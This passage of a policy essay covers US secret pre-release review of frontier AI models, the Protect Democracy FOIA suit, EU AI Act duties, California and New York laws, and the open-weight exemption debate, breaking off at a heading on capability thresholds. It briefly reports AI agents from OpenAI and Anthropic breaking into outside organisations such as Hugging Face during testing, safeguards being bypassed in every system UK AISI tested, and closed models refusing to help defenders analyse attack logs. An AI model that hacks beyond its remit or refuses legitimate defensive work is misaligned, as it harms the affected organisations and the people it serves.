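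If officials can approve models and select partners in secret, they can also reward friends. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee has to wait. In another example, a president holds back one company's model but approves one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner considers these risks serious because the administration has had a long dispute with Anthropic, but concedes that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

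These cases are hypothetical, and no one seems to have documented favouritism under the framework. The action against Anthropic may have an innocent explanation, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. But there is too little public information to rule out favouritism. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive. When Mythos 5 first became available again, only organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners could use it, and the government published neither their names nor its reasons for choosing them. With written criteria, a rejected organisation could at least compare its case with those that officials accepted.

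Published rules can still permit almost any decision if they are vague, for example if they let officials restrict any model with "national security risks." Conner therefore also wants mandatory disclosure when the government restricts a model, a right to challenge the restriction in court, and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it. The administration could publish its framework immediately, but those protections would need legislation.

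### The senators' questions and the lawsuit

Members of Congress have been trying to learn the rules since the summer. On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) asked officials to clarify their policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). Warner's office also criticized the standards for judging a model's national security risk as opaque (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). As of 13 October, basic questions were still open, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

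Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, went to court instead. The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it supports rigorous testing of frontier models. On 7 August it requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order these agencies to process the request quickly. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so documents that arrive after a long court case may describe a process that officials have already changed.

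The government produced 132 pages in September. They seem to have disclosed little, since *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) has the subtitle "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit that month.

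The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary by a small news site, reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. An index attached to the letter describes them:

| Withheld record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
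| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners officials had cleared, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The index includes details that the administration had not made public. Officials were already clearing partners for early access in June, more than a month before they finished the framework. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft order, which suggests that these four offices may hold no separate legal analysis of the framework.

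The government's national security claim is hard to reconcile with an August remark to Axios by a White House official, who treated the framework as unclassified. FOIA's national security exemption protects only properly classified information. Either officials had classified at least part of the text by October or the August remark was wrong. The privilege claim may also be open to challenge, because one of the privileges the government cites protects advice given before a decision, and the framework is a finished document. But the government also cites the presidential communications privilege, which can extend to final documents. No court seems to have ruled on any of these claims by early December 2026.

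### Checking the test without publishing it

Outsiders could read a complete set of published procedures and still not know whether the classified test is a good one. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, objects that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks. A poor test could clear a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and because so few people can examine the test, the mistake might last for years.

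Outside scrutiny has already been useful. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues that researchers who want to prevent another such incident can't tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

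In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a way to check a test that remains classified. Under the June order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, which are nonprofit organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

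This proposal would probably catch technical mistakes, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less to prevent favouritism. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which already has contracts with these centres, so the assessors would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government.

Liu's other proposal deals more directly with unequal access. NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. A water utility or a maintainer of widely used open-source software could then see whether it qualified. Officials could publish these criteria without revealing anything about the hacking test.

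### What has to stay secret

The administration's best argument for secrecy is that publishing the test questions can make the test unreliable. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. If evaluators publish a test with its answers, people copy it into forums, papers and code collections, and later models learn the answers in training. Those models can then answer from memory and score higher without being more capable. As a result, evaluators may send a harmless model to review or lose confidence in the test.

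A dishonest developer could use the questions to train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. Some tasks in hacking tests may also contain a working attack on real software, which criminals could use before anyone fixes the flaw. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

Evaluators can reduce leakage by writing new questions for each round, but this takes experts and money. They can also publish some tests, as UK AISI does, and keep others secret. A small developer could use the published tests to estimate roughly how well its model performs. Those scores would become less reliable as the questions spread, so the government would still need a secret test for its final decision.

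These arguments give no reason to hide the procedure. Driving examiners tell learners which manoeuvres to practise and keep the route to themselves, and the government could divide its AI review in a similar way:

| Part of the review | What officials could publish | What they could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | The risk domains and the general kinds of ability | Test questions, answers and exploit details |
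| Threshold | A description in words of the ability that causes concern | The exact score |
| Procedure | The responsible office, the forms of access and the time limits | Where and how the government stores a model |
| Challenges to a decision | Who hears an appeal and on what grounds | Classified evidence in a particular case |
| Trusted partners | The criteria and how to apply | Names, while publication would make a partner a target for hackers |
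| Results | Totals and general findings | Flaws that nobody has repaired |

The threshold is the hardest of these to divide. Even the exact score would be of limited use to a developer who had never seen the questions, but a developer who could submit many versions of a model and see each result might learn to aim just below it. Describing the threshold in words carries less of this risk and still gives a company some warning.

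Britain already publishes its results, so the obstacles to publication may be more political than technical. Hickok points to news, days after the June order, that the US administration had asked the government's testing centre to stop issuing public reports on models.

The critics largely accept this kind of split. ARI and its fellow signatories allow for withheld portions, and Protect Democracy left the classified benchmarks and thresholds out of its request. Liu's proposals would also keep the test classified. The order allows the same compromise, because it classifies only the benchmarking process. But the administration has not accepted it in practice. FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from exempt material, and in October the government told Protect Democracy that none of the 60 pages contained such a part.

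## The case for testing and safety duties set by law

Even if the White House published its framework, any developer could still decline to take part. Supporters of legislation want testing to be a legal duty. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and safety standards that the government sets and can enforce. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

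### Why a duty might work better than an agreement

A company has more reason to delay government evaluation of a model when its own tests have gone badly, which is when the government most needs to see the model. The Next Web reports that the European Union sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The EU could not compel access until August.

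A law can also protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models and a proper evaluation takes a month. Under a voluntary scheme, the one that waits for its results may lose customers to the one that doesn't. A law that requires both to test removes that disadvantage. The benefit is smaller if foreign competitors escape the rule, so the EU applies its law to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

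Legislation can restrain officials too. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the company had little time to respond and no published standard to argue against. The EU's procedure for fines is much slower and more open. The European Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The European Commission's *Article 101* then allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are weaker in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

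### Which models fall under the EU's strictest rules

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and harm public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control as examples. The American review, by contrast, has a threshold only for hacking.

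According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. Researchers often estimate training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is over it.

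A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue in the same notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof. A company that used a lot of computing power to train a model in a narrow skill might submit test results showing that the model is weak at everything dangerous. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

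The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computing used. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, whereas outsiders cannot see which models the American framework covers.

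### What developers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including test results, and to give essential information to companies that build on the model. The provider also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. These basic duties do not apply to very small models, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations.

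activemind.legal's *Article 55* lists the further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. The developer does most of this testing itself or hires someone to do it. The Act does not require a government test or a permit before release.

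A Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control risks, and then a report on each model. The developer sends both to the AI Office, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western laboratories signed, though Meta did not. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its alternative method is adequate. Following the Code would probably cost a small firm less than inventing its own method.

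The Code makes some allowances for small and medium-sized firms, which in EU law generally have fewer than 250 staff. They can put less detail in their model reports if their size requires it. The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test many models, and a small firm that struggles to arrange this can ask the AI Office for support, though the office doesn't have to help. These allowances reduce the paperwork, but the firm still has to evaluate its model.

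Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53 if they publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use under a free licence. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that they must not make money from the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so a university that released a very capable open-weight model would have the same duties to evaluate and report as a large company.

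Many smaller developers modify someone else's model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a developer may become the legal provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. Few small firms could afford that much computation, so most can modify a large model without taking on its maker's duties. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts.

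### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". If those fail, it can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

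The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The office can use outside experts. The July regulation allows much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets, including the weights, the source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing, to keep the test questions secret.

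Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is itself punishable. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine under these powers, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Using them could also be politically risky. In the summer, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law.

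Anthropic and OpenAI may become the first real test of these legal duties. AI agents from both companies broke into outside organisations during testing in 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

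The Act may not cover what happened. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission cannot punish a company for an accident during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. But that duty applies to providers of models the Act covers, and the companies can reply that an unreleased research model is not yet one of them. If they are right, the EU's strictest rules did not yet apply when these agents did their damage.

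### California and New York

American states have acted before Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect a year later. Both laws combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
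|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations (developer can rebut) | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
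| Officials can demand a model for testing | Yes | No | No |

In California, a developer above both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The fines apply only to developers above both thresholds. A firm below the computing threshold has no duties under either law, even if its model is unusually good at something dangerous.

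These are mainly disclosure laws. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, but the public could at least read and criticise it.

### Bills in Congress and what the laboratories want

House members proposed two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would base developers' duties on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, said it concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models. The bill would also set uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

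The AI Kill Switch Act deals more with controlling models than with testing them. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. What counted as such a scenario would depend largely on how officials interpreted "risky". Neither bill seems to have passed the House by early December 2026.

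Senate negotiators have discussed stronger powers. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reports that their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). None of this seems to have become law by early December.

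Supporters of regulation disagree about whether federal law should override state law. ARI and its allies want any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and they warn against giving up strong state laws for weaker national ones. A small developer might prefer a single law, since it can't easily keep lawyers for every state. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a statute that officials rarely enforced, developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

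The largest laboratories also want different forms of oversight. Anthropic has called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block models. OpenAI wants one national standard, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supports mandatory outside reviews. Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal oversight, similar to FINRA in the securities industry.

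Anthropic's proposal gives the government the most control, and would replace improvised measures like the June export controls with a power defined by Congress. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how strict the single standard should be. Google's would probably produce technical rules fastest, but smaller developers would need a vote on those rules. All three companies can pay for a lot of testing, so their support for compulsory duties is weak evidence that a smaller firm could afford them.

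### Cost, ageing rules and the Constitution

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. If evaluating a model and documenting the results cost $2 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $10 million. The American state laws largely avoid this problem by setting a revenue threshold, though a small firm can also make a dangerous model. The EU has no such threshold. Its maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so companies with a turnover below €500 million could be fined a larger share of it than bigger companies. A firm with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover. This is unlikely because Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, but a small company's investors may still worry.

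Statutes can also fall behind the technology. The EU's legislators anticipated this and let the Commission change the computing threshold and add benchmarks without a new law. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year. Even so, the EU had to amend the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, after what the European Commission called "implementation challenges". The dispute over research models is a more serious example, because it concerns whether the law applies at all to dangerous behaviour before release, which the Commission cannot resolve by changing a threshold.

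In the United States, a law requiring approval before release would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to license speech in advance, and courts have treated some computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognised that the government may have strong reasons to regulate what code does.

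No court seems to have settled whether a model's weights count as speech. The government could argue that it is regulating a tool's ability to break into computers, and that the weights, unlike source code, communicate almost nothing to a human reader. A developer that publishes weights for other researchers would have a better claim to free-speech protection than one selling access to a closed model. In film-licensing cases, the Supreme Court has required quick decisions, prompt review by a judge and that the censor bear the burden of proof. A law that let officials block releases would be more likely to survive in court if it included those safeguards and defined danger narrowly than if it let officials stop any model they considered unsafe. Audit and disclosure duties like those in the FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because they don't stop a release, but companies could still challenge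 them as compelled speech.

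## The case for exempting open-weight models from review before release

The EU's strictest duties apply to a highly capable model whether or not its developer publishes the weights. But on 4 August 2026, Trump administration officials told companies that the government's voluntary review would cover only closed models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. Supporters of the exemption think a review would delay models that many people depend on and do little to prevent misuse.

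### Who pressed for the exemption

The debate grew heated in July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of cracking down on Chinese AI. In a joint letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories. Google, Amazon and OpenAI had joined, but Anthropic had not.

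Many of these companies have a commercial interest in open models. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest because they sell access to closed models, although OpenAI signed.

The signatories did not mention the federal review, and there seems to be no public evidence that their letter led to the exemption. But they had good access to the people who made the decision. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary in the week before officials announced the decision. Trump's adviser David Sacks had also publicly championed open-weight models.

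The exemption may not last. At the August meeting, officials said they were considering whether to extend the framework to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capability. No official announcement seems to have followed by early December. Industry groups have continued to lobby, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

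### Open models trail the best closed ones

When Dahlkamp and colleagues reported the exemption, they noted that open models did not yet match the top American closed models. If the government is worried about the most advanced hacking abilities, it can reasonably spend its limited staff time on the models that have them.

However, the danger depends on what a model can do rather than how it ranks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials in spring 2026. An open model that reaches the same level a year later could do much the same, although defenders would have had a year to fix the flaws it can find. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks Chinese developers can stay within a few months of the American frontier by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

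The lag is also a better argument for a capability threshold than for an exemption. Open models below the threshold would not need review, and developers of open models above it could no longer argue that their models were too weak to need it. The change that WIRED reported would follow this logic.

### What a release adds to existing risks

A more careful argument for openness is based on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium only as well as a textbook does, publishing it adds little risk. It may add a lot if the model can also work out why a beginner's culture keeps dying, which used to take an experienced microbiologist.

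In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what would exist without them. An analyst first describes a specific threat, then estimates how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences work against it. Next the analyst looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

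The US government took up the same question that year. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024 and reported in July. It compared open models with closed models and other technologies, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about open models and be ready to act if the risks grew. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan also encouraged open models.

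Supporters of the exemption can fairly cite NTIA's decision not to recommend restrictions on open-weight models. But NTIA's plan depended on testing, because nobody can tell how much a new model adds to existing risks without measuring what it can do. Developers therefore have good reason to use the marginal-risk argument against a ban, but it gives them little reason to refuse an evaluation.

The result also depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a determined attacker may already be able to get dangerous help from a closed model. Compared with that, an open release adds less risk. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness or close the attacker's account, while someone who has downloaded an open model can use it for as long as they like.

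Comparing each model only with the previous one can also let small increases in risk add up. Suppose officials accept any release that raises a beginner's chance of completing a harmful task by no more than three percentage points. Ten releases in a row could then raise it by 30 points without any failing the test. Evaluators could avoid this by also comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date.

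Hardware requirements somewhat limit the added risk. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that an engineer at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) told them most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale. Hardware is less of a barrier to attacks that need only one copy of a model, because a criminal could rent enough to run it.

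### Inspection by outsiders

The coalition compares open weights with open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which thousands of programmers can check for mistakes. Open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version, and test new safeguards, none of which they can do through a company's service. The signatories point out that closed models can also fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

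Weights are much harder to inspect than source code because nobody can simply read them. They are also only one part of an AI system. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) as separate components, and a developer can publish some without the others. A researcher who has the weights but not the training data may struggle to learn why a model behaves badly.

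Repairs also work differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. When programmers fix a flaw in the software, careful users install the update, but an attacker who prefers an old model has no reason to replace it. The coalition concedes that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse". Public inspection also begins only after publication, when attackers already have the model. Developers could get some of the benefit of that inspection earlier by giving independent researchers access before release.

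### Access for defenders

The best example of open models helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and carried out about 17,600 hacking actions around that time. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds. It used open models on its own machines instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A hospital or power company might also prefer a local model because it would not have to send sensitive records to an outside provider.

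Hugging Face's use of open models is good evidence that defenders need them, but not that a short review would harm defenders. The models it used were already available, and it could still have used them if the government had been reviewing a newer one. Better access to closed models would also help defenders, if small organisations could become trusted partners.

In a statement on Anthropic's website in late July, Amodei disputed the broader claim that open access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that the opposite was at least as likely. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The hacking examples the coalition relies on therefore don't settle whether developers should publish models with advanced biological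 abilities.

### The cost to small firms and universities

Few universities or start-ups can afford to train a large model from scratch. Open weights let them adapt someone else's model, which the coalition argues spreads the benefits of AI more widely. A review could delay such models and make them more expensive to produce. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, warns in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) that large companies can absorb months of legal and compliance costs, but smaller developers can't.

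The case for an exemption depends largely on who would have to do the work of a review. If the review applied only to the original release of a highly capable model, the work would fall to the original developer, often a large company such as Nvidia. A university that later adapted the model for medical research would have nothing to submit. Amodei also supports fully exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia.

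A small developer near the frontier would have a problem, however, because it might need lawyers, secure storage and staff to answer officials' questions, and its investors might not wait. The government could reduce this burden by doing more of the testing itself or setting a firm deadline. Oktenli's objection is most convincing if the government does neither.

### Competition with China

Supporters of the exemption also fear that developers around the world will build on Chinese models if review delays American ones. Chinese open models generally trail the best American models but are growing more popular, which Brookings attributes to their low prices and the freedom to download and adapt them. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according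 to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a US government commission on China.

Each of these derivatives can make the original more useful and attract more developers to it. Chip companies can also adapt their products to a popular model, so supporters worry about hardware as well as software. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts targeted controls on frontier capabilities but warns that overly broad restrictions push developers towards Chinese models and hardware. Some Chinese scholars also hope for political influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

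Chinese models took the lead in downloads before the federal review existed, so the review can't have caused that lead. Their low prices would still attract users if American developers published without delay. An American developer might lose some customers because of a pause of up to 30 days, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

China may also restrict its own releases. Cheung and Wang describe growing support there for a tiered system that would leave basic models free, require security reviews for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones unpublished. This is not yet law, but the Commerce Ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Alibaba and ByteDance already keep some models closed for business reasons. If Beijing adopted such a system, Chinese models would be less likely to fill the gap left by a delayed American one.

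The exemption might even help Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Chinese companies were never likely to take part in a voluntary American review, but the review can delay the release of closed American models that compete with theirs.

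The China argument is strongest when combined with the argument about marginal risk. If anyone can already download a Chinese model with the same dangerous abilities, delaying an American equivalent prevents very little harm. This reasoning would justify exempting open models that are no more dangerous than those already available, while the government would still review any that are more dangerous.

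### A review cannot control what happens after download

Oktenli's main objection is that a federal test of an open-weight model could be out of date within days. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so evaluators can test roughly what customers will use. Once a developer publishes weights, other people can train the model further, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or connect it to tools. Users might still believe that the government had approved every version. Oktenli would rather test the complete systems that organisations use, including their tools and permissions.

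Testing deployed systems would help with a hospital's AI agent, but criminals won't submit theirs. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals, and the developer has no accounts to close or conversations to monitor. Anthropic could shut off its Fable and Mythos models for everyone in June, but the developer of an open-weight model can't delete the copies that others have already made.

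This makes the period before publication more important for open models than for closed ones. A review during that period can't bind downloaders, but the developer can learn from it what they would be getting. The government has few options after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. As it stood in August, the exemption excluded from review the models that developers control least after release.

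### Exemption from delay, from testing or from help

Because the framework is voluntary, open-weight developers would have no legal duty to delay a release even without the exemption. The exemption mainly spares them from pressure to delay, and most of the coalition's arguments support sparing them. The government could still test a model while its developer prepared to publish it.

The coalition did not ask for an exemption from all testing, which would go much further than an exemption from review before release. Its members called for public investment in evaluation tools and praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". CAISI already tests published models, so an exemption from all testing would achieve little unless the government agreed to stop testing them.

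Some open-weight developers may want the government's help. A small company probably has no experts on chemical weapons and can't run a classified hacking test. But Nolan reported that some developers don't know whether they can submit a model. Oktenli supports the exemption but wants open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, along with details of how they trained their models. The administration could satisfy both wishes by offering open-weight developers a test on request, without expecting them to delay release.

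Amodei wants the government to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but opposes a ban on open weights. The hardest disagreement is over what should happen if a test finds a serious danger. The developer of a closed model can add filters or limit access to selected customers. An open-weight developer can retrain the model, but if that fails, it has to either withhold the weights or publish them knowing that others can use the dangerous ability. If testing were voluntary, the developer would make that decision alone.

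## How to set a threshold for dangerous capability

Every scheme for reviewing AI models needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. A poor rule lets dangerous models skip review or delays harmless ones. Governments have four main options for what triggers a review: the computing power used in training, the developer's size or revenue, how the model compares with the best current model, and its measured ability at a harmful task.

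### Four possible triggers

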